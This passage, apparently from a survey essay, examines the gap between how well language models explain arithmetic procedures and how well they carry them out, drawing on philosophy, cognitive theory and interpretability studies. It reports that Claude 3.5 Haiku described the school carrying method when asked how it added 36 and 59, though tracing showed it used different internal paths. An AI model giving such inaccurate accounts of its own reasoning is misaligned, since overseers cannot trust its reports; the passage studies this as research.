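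*InvestPhilBench* (Chen and Qu, 2026), which tests how well models know the methods of famous investors, uses Anderson's theory to argue that training on text cannot supply this practice. Chen and Qu say that text is a declarative medium and that a learner must apply a procedure to compile it. Their example is Warren Buffett's checklist, whose first question is whether he understands the business. He has said that he does not understand pharmaceuticals, so a model applying his method should reject a drug company at once. A model that goes on to discuss the company's price-to-earnings ratio may know each item on the list but has not followed the procedure.

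In Chen and Qu's preliminary results, the strongest models scored about 0.77 for reproducing the individual steps of an investor's method, but only 0.57 to 0.62 for applying a method to a new case. This resembles the explain-execute gap, although the two scores come from different questions, and they warn that different judges graded different models.

Chen and Qu's claim about text is too strong. When a training text contains "5 + 4 = 9", the model has to predict the 9, and training corrects it if it gave the 9 too low a probability. This is close to doing an exercise and seeing the answer. Still, the exercises in ordinary text may be too few, or may leave out too many steps, for a model to learn a long procedure reliably. Chen and Qu suggest that feedback on each step during training could approximate the practice that Anderson described.

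In *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution*, Ben Slama and Armetta (2026) had a small model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, practice the parts of multiplication before the whole. They first trained it to multiply two digits, add a carry, pick a digit out of a number and attach a digit to the left of a number. They then trained it on 1,800 complete examples, each of which multiplied a four- to six-digit number by a single digit and described every step in words. The model scored between 99% and 99.8% on the parts but only 42.1% on complete multiplications. A version trained directly on the whole task, without the intermediate steps, scored 13.5%.

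The practice helped, but mistakes in the small operations alone cannot account for the remaining errors. Multiplying a five-digit number by one digit takes about 20 of these operations. At the accuracies Ben Slama and Armetta report, the model should have finished about 91% of such problems without a mistake if slips were independent. It had more trouble keeping the steps in order and carrying the right numbers forward than with the steps themselves. The reported accuracies were also measured before the last round of training, which may have weakened the model's skill at the small operations. A schoolchild who knows the times tables can also lose track of a carry, so this failure looks like a beginner's. Yet the model had nearly 2,000 examples with every step spelled out, and it still failed more often than it succeeded.

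Two other studies from 2026 used written procedures in more complicated work. In both, the models could write programs or use tools, so the results measure whether a model can act on instructions, not whether it can execute a calculation unaided.

*From Execution to Capability* (Dong, Zhao and Xu, 2026) tests whether advice drawn from past mistakes helps a model write scientific programs. A separate model compared successful and failed attempts and turned the differences into general procedures, which covered when to apply a piece of advice, what to check and which errors to avoid. The researchers then put these procedures in the prompts of two Qwen models, one with 27 billion parameters and one with 9 billion. The table gives the percentage of problems solved and the corresponding counts, which are calculated from the percentages.

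| | Without procedures | With procedures |
|---|---|---|
| 27B model, 30 held-out problems | 3.30% (1) | 13.33% (4) |
| 9B model, 30 held-out problems | 3.33% (1) | 6.67% (2) |
| 27B model, all 80 problems | 14.99% (12) | 21.25% (17) |
| 9B model, all 80 problems | 8.75% (7) | 8.75% (7) |

Dong and colleagues call the difference an *abstraction-execution gap*, because the same written procedures helped the larger model more than the smaller one. The evidence is thin on the held-out problems, which played no part in developing the procedures. With the procedures, the larger model solved three more of these problems and the smaller one solved one more. The 140 smaller steps in those problems give somewhat better support. The larger model went from 51 correct steps to 59 with the procedures, while the smaller one fell from 41 to 38. But the researchers did not ask either model to explain the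 procedures, so the smaller model may have misunderstood them.

Dong and colleagues then showed the larger model the procedures, had it write solutions, and trained the smaller model on those solutions without showing it the procedures. The smaller model solved 16 of 80 problems, up from 7. A control version, trained on solutions the larger model had written without the procedures, solved 11. Only two of the nine additional problems were among the 30 held-out ones, and 35 of the other 50 had been used to produce training material.

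Putting the procedures back into the trained model's prompt made it perform worse. Dong and colleagues suggest that the model may have absorbed the procedures into its ordinary behaviour, so that repeating them in the prompt interfered. That would closely resemble compilation in Anderson's theory, and the model would be like a practised typist who has to think about each key. Another possible explanation is that its training prompts never included such procedures. Even if the first explanation is right, the larger model turned the instructions into actions, whereas in Anderson's theory the learner has to do this.

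Zhou and colleagues had a model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, do more of that work itself. They gave it expert-written instructions for various computer tasks and compared four ways of using the instructions on the SkillsBench benchmark.

| Method | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Use the instructions directly | 35.0% |
| Write a detailed plan first, because the prompt says to | 45.0% |
| The same, after training on a stronger model's plans and actions | 60.0% |
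| The same, after further training by trial and reward | 62.0% |

The plans looked like informal programs, listing the steps in order, what each one needed, what it should produce and what to do if a check failed. Asking for such a plan added ten percentage points even without training, so the model could already do more with the instructions than it usually did. This resembles what happened with the adults who began to follow the plus sign once the experimenter drew attention to it.

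Most of the later improvement came from imitation. The model copied successful work by DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 61.67% in the same setup, and reached about the same level. Training by trial and reward is closer to human practice, because the model attempts a task and a program checks the result, but it added only two points. This small gain does not show that practice matters little for models, because the model was already a reasoning model and had just learned from examples, and two points amount to about two tasks on a benchmark of fewer than 90.

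All three studies show that training can narrow the gap between instructions and performance. None tested whether the models got worse at explaining as they got better at executing, as stage theory predicts for people who reach the last stage. Ben Slama and Armetta's model could hardly have shown this decline, since it had to write out every step to get its answer. Researchers have also trained small transformers to multiply while gradually removing the written steps, which comes closer to compilation.

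### Explanations without a beginner's stage

The comparison with beginners is weakest when it comes to explanation. A child who has just learned long multiplication can recite the steps but will often struggle to say why they work or to describe another method. A current model can usually do both, as well as correct a pupil's mistake and explain the method in several languages. People who can explain this well have normally done many multiplications themselves. A model learns to explain from texts that such people wrote, so it can explain like an experienced teacher without having gone through the slow, unsure stage that the teacher did.

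Explanation also plays a different role in how people and models learn. In Anderson's theory, a stated rule guides a beginner's first attempts, and practice turns it into a skill. Zhang argues that a model's ability to multiply may owe little to its ability to describe multiplication, although a description in the prompt can still help.

Beginners' errors are also usually easier to understand than Qwen3-8B's failure to add 5 and 4. Pupils do make careless slips of this kind, but none of the studies here measured how often. People who showed goal neglect rarely went back to ignoring the requirement once they had started to follow it, whereas a model can get the same sum right on one run and wrong on the next.

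Patients with frontal damage are a closer match than beginners for a model that explains procedures fluently, because they are adults who learned to speak and act competently before their injury. But Luria's patient failed to raise his hand even though he could have done so easily if he had tried. When a model fails at ten-digit multiplication, researchers first have to establish whether it ever had the ability.

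## The view that explaining is itself a skill

Another view is that explaining a procedure is itself a skill, which a model learns separately from carrying the procedure out. On this view, a model doesn't act by consulting a store of stated facts. It learned to explain long multiplication from textbooks and teachers' answers, and it learned to multiply mostly from worked sums, so it can be good at either one without the other. The views described so far treat a correct explanation as a sign of knowledge and try to account for why that knowledge doesn't produce correct multiplication. On this view, it is a mistake to ask that question, because it applies to models a division between "knowledge" and "skill" that was drawn for people.

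Zhang also claims that training never connects the description of a procedure to its execution, but he regards this as a defect. On the present view, it is no more a defect than a good cook's inability to drive, although explaining and executing a procedure overlap more than cooking and driving do. Many explanations of long multiplication include a worked example, and a model has to calculate to write a new one.

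### Ryle's regress

Gilbert Ryle gave the view its philosophical basis in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). His argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that acting intelligently always requires first considering a truth about how to act.
2. Considering a truth is itself something a person can do intelligently or stupidly. A cook may recall a maxim that has nothing to do with the dish.
3. To consider the first truth intelligently, the person must first consider a second truth, about how to consider the first.
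4. The second truth requires a third, and so on without end, so nobody could ever begin to act.
5. People do act intelligently, so the supposition is false.

Ryle also thought that theorising, like other practices, is something people do well or badly. If so, explaining long multiplication requires know-how, just as multiplying does.

In his lecture *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Gilbert Ryle adapted a puzzle by Lewis Carroll. A pupil accepts the premises of an argument but doesn't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher states the rule that links the premises to the conclusion, and the pupil accepts that too, but still doesn't draw the conclusion. More rules won't help, because the pupil lacks the ability to apply them. A model with instructions in its prompt is in a similar position, because however detailed the instructions are, at some point it has to carry out a step, such as adding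 5 and 4, without further instruction.

Instructions can still reduce what a model has to do unaided, as they did for Claude Sonnet 4 on five-digit multiplications. A prompt and a chain of thought both contain statements that the model reads as it works. The claim that models have no stated facts to consult is therefore more plausible for what a model learned in training than for what is in its prompt or chain of thought.

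Ryle would probably say that a model that can describe long multiplication but fails at it knows how to explain but not how to multiply. He wrote that a boy who can only recite the rules of chess does not know how to play, and that a boy who makes the right moves knows how to play even if he cannot state the rules. But Ryle would not judge from a single calculation. He said we tell whether a marksman's bull's-eye was luck by looking at his other shots, his explanations and the advice he gives. So Ryle accepted that a good explanation is some evidence of skill in people, whereas the view that explaining is itself a skill denies that it is good evidence in models.

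### Stanley and Williamson's reply

In *Knowing How* (2001), the philosophers Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. They pointed out that the regress argument needs two premises. The first is that whoever does something uses knowledge of how to do it. The second is that whoever uses knowledge of a fact contemplates that fact.

The first premise can only apply to intentional actions, because people digest food without knowing how. The second is true only if people can contemplate a fact without intending to, since someone who opens a door by turning the knob uses the knowledge that this opens it, usually without thinking about it. But if contemplating a fact need not be intentional, the first premise does not apply to it, and the regress stops after one step.

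In simplified form, their own account is

S knows how to do F if and only if, for some way w, S knows that w is a way for S to do F, and thinks of w practically

The last condition deals with cases like Hannah's. She can't ride a bicycle, and a friend points to a passing cyclist and tells her that this is a way for her to ride. Hannah now knows a truth about how to ride, but she still doesn't know how to ride, because she doesn't think of that way of riding in the practical manner. A common objection is that thinking of something "practically" is the same thing as knowing how to do it.

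If a model knows anything, one that states the steps of long multiplication but fails to carry them out may be like Hannah. It may instead be like the pianist who loses both arms and still knows how to play, since a model that has to give a ten-digit product immediately could know how to multiply but lack the working space to do it. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to give the model enough working space and see whether it still fails.

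Ryle and his critics disagree about whether what Hannah lacks is a piece of knowledge. Whether a model uses the same internal mechanisms to explain and to multiply is an empirical question, which settling their disagreement would not answer.

### Stored facts without a rule book

The philosopher Céline Budding writes in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) that a traditional expert system has explicit knowledge because it retrieves rules from a database. A neural network has no such database, and its individual weights generally don't correspond to individual rules, but it may do more than behave as if it followed a rule. Budding calls this middle case *tacit knowledge*, as the philosopher Martin Davies defined the term in 1990.

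Davies uses "tacit" differently from Polanyi. For Davies, knowledge is tacit if the system does not represent it explicitly, even if the system can state it. A model that can output the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" could still have only tacit knowledge of that fact.

Davies mainly requires that a single internal mechanism underlie all the answers that depend on the same fact. A network that had memorised the answer to each question separately could give the same answers without meeting this requirement. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by altering the mechanism, because answers that share it should change together.

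Davies doubted that networks of this kind could qualify, because they represent "coffee" differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so nothing common to both phrases would trigger the same mechanism. Budding replies that language models represent inputs with similar meanings by similar lists of numbers, which is enough for the models to process those inputs in similar ways.

Her evidence comes from Meng and colleagues, who in 2022 edited facts in GPT-J, an early language model. In her example, an edit changes the Eiffel Tower's location to Berlin, and the model then describes passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way to it. The edits usually changed the answers to reworded questions too, and left most unrelated answers unchanged. She adds that a later study found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, so it is unclear where the mechanism is.

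These results count against an extreme version of the view, on which a model learns every performance separately. Editing one stored association changed both a plain statement of where the tower is and a description of a walk. But the edits changed facts rather than procedures. A closer test would be to edit a model so that it gives a wrong description of how to carry, and see whether it also makes carrying errors when it adds. If explaining and executing are separate performances, its sums should stay the same.

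### Explanations as more output

In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024), Microsoft researcher Advait Sarkar describes a model's explanation of its answer as "simply another execution of the language model". He argues that this second run has no access to the weights or internal activity behind the first, so it cannot report on them. He calls the results "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they are supposed to explain. He thinks they can still be useful, for example by prompting users to question an answer.

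Sarkar is discussing a model's explanations of its own output, not of a general method. Suppose a user asks Qwen3-8B why it wrote 4858 and it replies with the textbook rule for carrying. That reply would correctly describe how to add but poorly describe what happened inside the network. His argument therefore implies that a correct explanation of long multiplication is weak evidence of how a model multiplies, not that models explain the method badly. The view that explaining is itself a skill depends on this implication.

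His claim that models cannot report on their own processing is less secure, because it assumes that they have no access to information about that processing. Within a conversation, though, the attention mechanism gives a model access to the internal states it computed for earlier words, as well as to the words themselves. Whether the model can use those states to describe its own processing is an empirical question.

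In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (2026), the sociologist of science Harry Collins and the computer scientist Simon Thorne account for good explanations differently. They argue that the intelligence in a model's answers belongs to the people who wrote its training text. New knowledge usually spreads first through talk within small groups of experts. For example, early builders of one kind of laser often failed because they worked from circuit diagrams and placed a heavy capacitor on the bench. People in contact with a successful group copied its practice of mounting the capacitor above the laser, which kept a connecting lead short. Scientists did not widely understand or write down why this mattered until later.

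Models learn mainly from writing, so Collins and Thorne expect them to do well on subjects that people have already settled in writing. In 2023, ChatGPT failed an altered version of the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a prize behind one of three doors. About a year later, models were solving it. Collins and Thorne attribute the change to new writing about the puzzle or manual corrections by developers, rather than better reasoning.

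Collins and Thorne's account fits the reversed gap quite well. Textbooks have long given a standard explanation of long multiplication, but the product of two random ten-digit numbers has probably never appeared in print. The account explains less well why DeepSeek-R1 could add up much longer lists of numbers than DeepSeek-V3. New writing about addition is unlikely to be the reason, since R1 had room for intermediate steps and was further trained to use them. Collins and Thorne accept that changes in training can improve models, and apply their argument mainly to sudden improvements on particular kinds of question.

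Collins and Thorne also distinguish actions that use the same movement every time, such as a salute, from actions that have to suit the social setting, such as a greeting. They expect the first kind to be easier for machines. Long multiplication is like the salute, and explaining it to a confused pupil is more like the greeting. Pocket calculators fit this expectation, but a language model that explains multiplication better than it multiplies reverses it. One answer is that the model can suit its explanations to the setting because it learned from the explanations of teachers who did so.

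### Putting tutors' skill into words

If explaining is a separate skill, someone other than the expert may be better at it. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested this with mathematics tutoring. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 320 short exchanges in which a pupil in the first five years of school made a mistake, each with a reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert. They asked GPT-4o to describe the experts' thinking as a series of steps. For comparison, they used a three-step framework that an earlier team had built from interviews with four expert tutors.

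The researchers tested each set of guidance in two ways. GPT-4o used it to respond to pupils' mistakes in new exchanges, and 456 people with no experience of tutoring mathematics did the same after reading it. GPT-4o also scored all the replies from 0 to 10. The score for its own replies was an average of usefulness, caring and sounding human, while the score for the novices' replies was an average of usefulness and caring only.

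| Guidance | GPT-4o's gain over no guidance | Novices' distance below the experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.84 |
| Framework from interviews with experts | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Written by GPT-4o without the exchanges | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Written by GPT-4o from the exchanges, in three steps | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Written by GPT-4o from the exchanges, in any number of steps | 0.72 | −0.09 |

With the guidance in the last row, novices did as well as experts on this measure. But when GPT-4o was limited to three steps, as in the experts' framework, its guidance helped novices no more than the experts' did. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the format. The experts' framework lists types of error, strategies and intentions to choose from, while GPT-4o's eight steps give direct advice, such as to start by praising the pupil's effort.

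The guidance clearly made the novices' replies more caring than the experts' framework did, but not significantly more useful. Eight experienced tutors also rated a sample of replies, and their ratings agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's on caring (a correlation of 0.79) and less well on usefulness (0.54). The biggest problem for the paper's title is that people had evidently put much of this skill into words already. When GPT-4o used general tutoring tips from two American college websites, its replies scored about as well overall as when it used the guidance it had drawn from the experts, although the replies based on the tips were less useful.

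The study supports the idea that explaining a skill can be separate from having it, at least for people. The tutors' own account of their work helped novices less than an observer's account did. The study is weaker evidence about models, because GPT-4o was good at both explaining the skill and using it. Without guidance, its replies scored only 0.04 points below the experts'. Written guidance improved them, so the model's performance was not independent of the explanation in its prompt.

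### Internal states that a model can report

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports the strongest evidence that saying and doing are not completely separate. In neuroscience, global workspace theory holds that most brain processing is automatic, and that a small part becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. People can report that part and reason with it. Gurnee and colleagues looked for something that plays the same role in Claude models, without claiming that the models have experiences. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) recount in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that Gurnee and colleagues revised the paper partly in response to questions from two neuroscientists.

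Their method finds the words that an internal state makes a model more likely to say, now or later. For each layer ℓ they computed

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

where h_ℓ is the network's internal state at that layer and h_final is its state at the last layer, from which it chooses the next token. The derivative measures how much a small change in the first would change the second. They averaged it over many positions in 1,000 texts, so that the result reflects what the model could say in general rather than what it is about to say. Applying J_ℓ to a state gives a score for every word in the model's vocabulary.

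When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "soccer" scored highly before the model named it. When they replaced the pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, the model answered "rugby". The same kind of replacement also changed its reasoning. The model completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, but answered 6 after the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant". The word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer. Across 50 questions of this kind, the model gave the answer that matched the new word 70% of the time.

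The model therefore uses the same set of representations to report and to reason, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model learns to do each separately. The experiments also weaken Sarkar's claim that models have no access to their own processing. The researchers inserted the pattern for "lightning" while the model read a prompt asking whether it detected an implanted thought, and the model usually reported lightning.

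The model could do some tasks without these representations. In one experiment, researchers had the model read a Spanish passage and swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then identified the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when one sentence of the passage was in French.

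A second experiment used text broken into lines of roughly equal length. The model continued the text and broke the lines in about the right place, although the method found no numbers among the model's words. Changing any count in the forties to one in the sixties did not change where the model broke the lines. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, the method did find numbers. The model answered 46, and after the same change it answered 65.

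This looks like the way people can do some things without the knowledge they would need to describe them. But the typists could not say where many letters were on the keyboard, while the model gave the line length correctly when asked. The model is more like a driver who changes gear without thinking but can say which gear the car is in.

Gurnee and colleagues tested which abilities depend on the reportable representations by removing the ten most active ones at each position across a range of layers. Performance on multiple-choice questions and sentiment judgements barely changed, while accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero. Performance on school mathematics problems dropped less when the model could write out its steps, probably because the written steps held the intermediate results.

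This could explain the reversed gap. In people, a practised skill runs automatically and explaining it takes deliberate thought. In a model, repeating a familiar explanation may be closer to continuing a text automatically, while calculating with new numbers requires holding intermediate results. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 became prominent in turn at successive layers. However, summarising and writing sonnets also got much worse when the researchers removed the representations, so explaining long multiplication might too. In Gurnee and colleagues' tests of report, the model had to give a word or a number, which is much less than explaining a procedure.

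## How models do arithmetic compared with how they explain it

A model that explains long multiplication correctly but gets a product wrong may never have learned to multiply, may use a different method from the one it describes, or may know the method but lack the working space to carry it out. Researchers have investigated these possibilities by examining the networks' internal workings and the pattern of their mistakes. The evidence points fairly clearly to a different method when models add small numbers, but it is more mixed for multiplication and depends on the model and how much it writes down.

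### Adding 36 and 59

Researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They identified *features*, patterns of activity in the network that respond to something a person can recognise, and how these influenced one another. The model used two paths at once. One estimated the size of the answer, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activating a feature for sums near 92. The other worked out the last digit, with features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activating a feature for sums ending in 5.

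Together, these gave 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The rough estimate replaces the carrying step in the school method, and it doesn't have to be very accurate, because any estimate between 90 and 100 would give 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method instead, saying it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The researchers traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same two paths. In their view, the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and separately learned to add by developing whatever circuits predicted the right numbers. This agrees with Sarkar's argument that a model's account of its own answer is simply more output.

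The model's method is also quite general. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations, where nobody had asked for a sum. One citation was to volume 36 of a journal, and the year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the model added the two and predicted 1995 as the publication year. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998. This is good evidence that the model was adding rather than recalling the date.

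The model's explanation correctly describes how to add, and its execution is also right, so the case belongs in cell *a*. But the explanation is wrong as a report of what the model did. In that respect the model resembles the expert in cell *c*, who performs well and can't say how. Unlike the typists, who misplaced letters or couldn't place them, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a complete and fluent account of a method it had not used.

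### Numbers on a circle

Other models also seem to add in ways that people don't. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a general-purpose addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that works on circular representations of numbers. Its example is finding the month six months after August, and Goodfire suspects that people don't use the model's strategy for this.

In a simplified example of addition on a circle, the digits 0 to 9 are spaced evenly, 36 degrees apart, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324 degrees. Adding the angles gives 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of 5. Because a full turn doesn't change the position, the result gives the last digit of the sum but not whether the sum is 5 or 15.

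A model therefore needs something else to track size. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) reports that Kantamneni and Tegmark found that models represent numbers on a helix, a circle stretched out along a line, and add two numbers by manipulating their helices. The position around the helix can give the last digit, and the position along it can give the size, much like the two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

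Nikankin and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a collection of narrow rules that together produce the answer. The later findings are consistent with this, since "a number near 36 plus a number near 60 is near 92" is such a rule, but they also show that some of the rules are broad enough to work on sums in very different texts. A model that adds this way has the skill of adding two-digit numbers, even though it has described a different method.

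### What a network has to learn to multiply

Multiplication is harder because every digit of one number meets every digit of the other. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, studied small transformers that multiply two four-digit numbers without writing any intermediate steps. They number the digits from the right, starting at 0, and call the digits of the two factors a and b. Each digit c of the answer then follows from a running sum t:

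tₖ = (sum of all aᵢ × bⱼ with i + j = k) + rₖ₋₁

cₖ = the last digit of tₖ, and rₖ = tₖ with its last digit removed

To find the thousands digit of 8331 × 5015, a network must add four products: 1 × 5 + 3 × 0 + 3 × 1 + 8 × 5 = 48. Adding the 1 carried from the hundreds column gives 49, so the digit is 9 and the carry is 4. The carried 1 depends on all the products to the right. The middle digits therefore depend on information from many places in the input, which Bai and colleagues call a *long-range dependency*.

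A two-layer transformer trained on 80,800 multiplication examples, which gave only the two factors and the answer, got about 81% of individual digits right but only about 1% of whole answers. It quickly learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, then the hundreds digit, but never learned the four digits in between. A 12-layer network stopped improving at the same point.

A method called *implicit chain of thought* worked much better. At first, the training examples included the intermediate steps. For 12 × 34, these would be 48, 360 and the running sum 408. In each round of training, the researchers removed eight more tokens from the start of the steps, until only the factors and the answer remained. A model with the same two-layer design then multiplied all 1,000 test pairs correctly without writing any steps.

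To see what each network had learned, researchers changed one digit of a factor at a time and measured the effect on each digit of the answer. In the successful network the right digits influenced the answer, while in the failed one some of the links to the middle digits were missing. The researchers could also read the running sum much more accurately from the successful network's internal activity than from the failed one's. The successful network's first layer processed pairs of digits, one from each factor, and stored the information needed for their product at various positions in the text. When the network wrote a digit of the answer, its second layer collected the necessary products from those positions.

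If the network failed because it didn't track the running sum, training it to do so should fix the problem. Bai and colleagues added a second training goal of predicting the running sum at each digit of the answer. The network reached 99% accuracy with no written steps at any stage.

These results count against Zhang's claim that transformers cannot multiply because of their architecture. The network that failed after ordinary training had the same architecture as the ones that succeeded after better training, so the difference came from training, at least for these networks.

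The network had favourable conditions, though. It only multiplied four-digit numbers, and it wrote the answer from right to left, so it could work out the carries as it went. A language model normally writes the leftmost digit first, before any of the digits that feed the carries. The experiment also doesn't show that ordinary training must fail. Bai and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which a fine-tuned model with 2 billion parameters reached 95%. They present this as a plateau, but it is far better than 1%.

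*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes that multiplication needs long-range dependencies, arguing that they come from writing numbers in a single line. If one lays out the digit products in a two-dimensional grid, each step needs only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. Children do roughly this when they write long multiplication in columns. A network built for one task is little evidence of whether a language model can multiply, but the argument helps explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash could multiply longer numbers when prompted to label every digit with its place.

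The gradual removal of written steps resembles knowledge compilation in Anderson's theory. The finished network multiplies perfectly but writes nothing about how it does so, which places it in cell *c*. However, it was trained only on digits and symbols, so it never had the language to explain multiplication. It shows that a transformer can learn to carry out a procedure without writing the steps, but not how this change affects a model's explanations.

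### Which multiplications fail

For larger models, researchers mostly have to work from the errors. Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, tested models from several companies on 10,000 multiplications, which they presented as text, as images and, where possible, as speech. They measured difficulty by *arithmetic load*:

load = (number of digits in both factors) × (number of non-zero digits in both factors)

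The load of 47 × 36 is 16, its four digits multiplied by its four nonzero digits. Adding two zeros to each factor gives 4700 × 3600, which has a load of 8 × 4 = 32. Multiplying two four-digit numbers without zeros has a load of 8 × 8 = 64. Zeros add less to the load than other digits because they make a number longer but add little work.

Accuracy fell steeply as load increased. The table shows roughly what their fitted curves imply for typed numbers of equal length without zeros.

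| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | Grok 4.20 | Qwen3-VL-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 digits each (load 36) | 91% | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| 4 digits each (load 64) | 18% | 68% | 67% | 72% |
| 5 digits each (load 100) | under 1% | under 1% | 3% | 8% |

As with the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy drops too suddenly to be explained by independent slips. Going from three digits to five raises the number of single-digit products only from 9 to 25, so independent slips would lower GPT-5.4's accuracy only from 99% to about 97%. The curves are approximate, and in most cases load explained only about half of the variation in results, but the actual drop is large enough that the conclusion would hold even if the curves were off by a good deal.

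When Balter and colleagues asked the models only to read the numbers, the models were right more than 99% of the time, whether the numbers came as text, images or speech. The same models often failed to multiply those numbers, so misreading cannot explain the failures.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did far better. It made no mistakes up to a load of 100, so the researchers extended the test to 400, and its accuracy began to fall only at around 360. An example at that load is 1632178320 × 5683473970, in which both factors have ten digits. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 failed every one of Zhang's problems of that length, even when given the steps.

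Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote at least ten times as much as the other models and took over an hour on each form of the test, while they took minutes. This suggests that working space limits the other models. Bai and colleagues caution that some commercial models may multiply correctly because they use tools, but a calculator would not start to fail at ten digits. However, this evidence compares different models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro may be better at multiplying for reasons other than its longer output. Balter and colleagues did not test it both with and without written steps.

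### Wrong digits that stay odd or even

If a model knows the right method and only slips in carrying it out, its wrong digits should look fairly random, or be off by one where it missed a carry. Bolton and colleagues tested this by having five small models answer 16,991 multiplication problems immediately, in at most ten tokens each. The problems ranged from one-digit numbers to a three-digit number times a four-digit one.

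Carries made the problems harder for Qwen3.5-2B. At every problem size except the largest, accuracy was highest when long multiplication would need no carries, as in 40 × 22, lower when one or two columns carried, and lowest when more did, as in 99 × 55. The largest size had too few problems without carries to compare. The model's wrong answers were on average only 1.1% away from the right ones, so, like Claude 3.5 Haiku, it seems to have estimated the size of the answer well.

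Of the model's 3,542 wrong tens digits, 92.7% had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct digit, compared with about 44% expected if the wrong digits were random. In the ten-thousands and hundred-thousands columns, most errors were off by one (64% and 85%, respectively), as one would expect from lost carries.

A possible reason is that the model keeps track of whether a digit is odd or even separately from which digit it is. Bai and colleagues found that their successful network represented the ten digits as the corners of a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other. A network that confused only digits on the same pentagon could write 5 for 9, but not 5 for 8. Nobody has shown that Qwen3.5-2B represents digits this way, and Bolton and colleagues leave the internal tests to future work.

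Qwen3-8B made a similar error when it answered 4858 instead of 4898. Its answer is within 1% of the right one, the last digit is right, and the wrong tens digit is odd, like the correct digit. But this is a single case from an older model that had written out its partial products, and a random wrong digit would also have been odd nearly half the time.

Among other small models, the pattern was weaker in Qwen3.5-0.8B (69.5%) and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (67.9%) and absent from Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-E2B, which were much less accurate overall. Qwen3.5-0.8B got more problems right than the larger Qwen3.5-2B (60.8% against 56.4%), so preserving whether a digit was odd or even did not by itself make a model better at multiplying. The errors suggest that Qwen3.5-2B was not using the school method internally with occasional slips, because that method gives no reason for 5 to replace 9 more often than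 8.

### Right products and a wrong sum

Models that write out their steps fail differently. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (Kasliwal, 2026) describes very small networks trained to write out arithmetic step by step. For 983 × 43, one of them split the factors into hundreds, tens and ones and correctly wrote all six products: 36,000, 2,700, 3,200, 240, 120 and 9. It then added them in a single step and got 43,992 instead of 42,269.

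Zhang's models and Qwen3-8B also went wrong at the final addition. Kasliwal blames the number of terms, because the network could add two numbers almost perfectly but had to add as many as nine at once without intermediate totals. The proposed remedy is to add the terms in pairs, starting with 36,000 + 2,700 = 38,700.

That remedy may not be enough, because the network added well only with numbers of up to three digits, the lengths it had practised. It scored 0 out of 486 on four-digit additions, and most of the sums in this problem would involve numbers at least that long. It may have lacked the skill to add any two of the larger terms, as well as the space to add all six. Kasliwal notes that the way GPT-2's tokenizer splits longer numbers may have contributed to the four-digit failures.

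The network's accuracy at division depended heavily on the written method. When it had to guess large multiples of the divisor, it solved about 4% of a small set of test problems. When it worked through the number digit by digit, as children learn at school, it solved 86.7% of 300 problems with single-digit divisors. The test sets differ, so the size of the improvement is only approximate. With two-digit divisors, the network solved only 9.4% of problems.

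After further training, the network's score on division by single-digit numbers fell from 86.7% to zero. The training data had restarted from the beginning, which covered only addition and subtraction, and the network got slightly better at adding. A shortage of working space cannot explain the drop, because the written method and the problems were the same before and after. All these results come from single training runs, so another run might give different figures.

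Kasliwal also cites an older, more sceptical account, *Faith and Fate* (2023), in which Dziri and colleagues argued that transformers match pieces of familiar calculations instead of executing an algorithm. The tiny network's failure on longer numbers fits that account. But Bai and colleagues' network multiplied pairs of numbers it had not seen in training, and did so by combining the products the algorithm requires.

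### Whether the answer depends on the written steps

A model can write out long multiplication correctly and still get its answer some other way. To test for this, Hong and colleagues waited until the model wrote a partial product, changed the number by between 1 and 9, and let the model continue. If the sum changed to match, the model was using what it had written. They used the results to train a classifier to predict whether the model will use its written products.

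The table shows how often each combination occurred on two-digit multiplications, as a percentage of answers.

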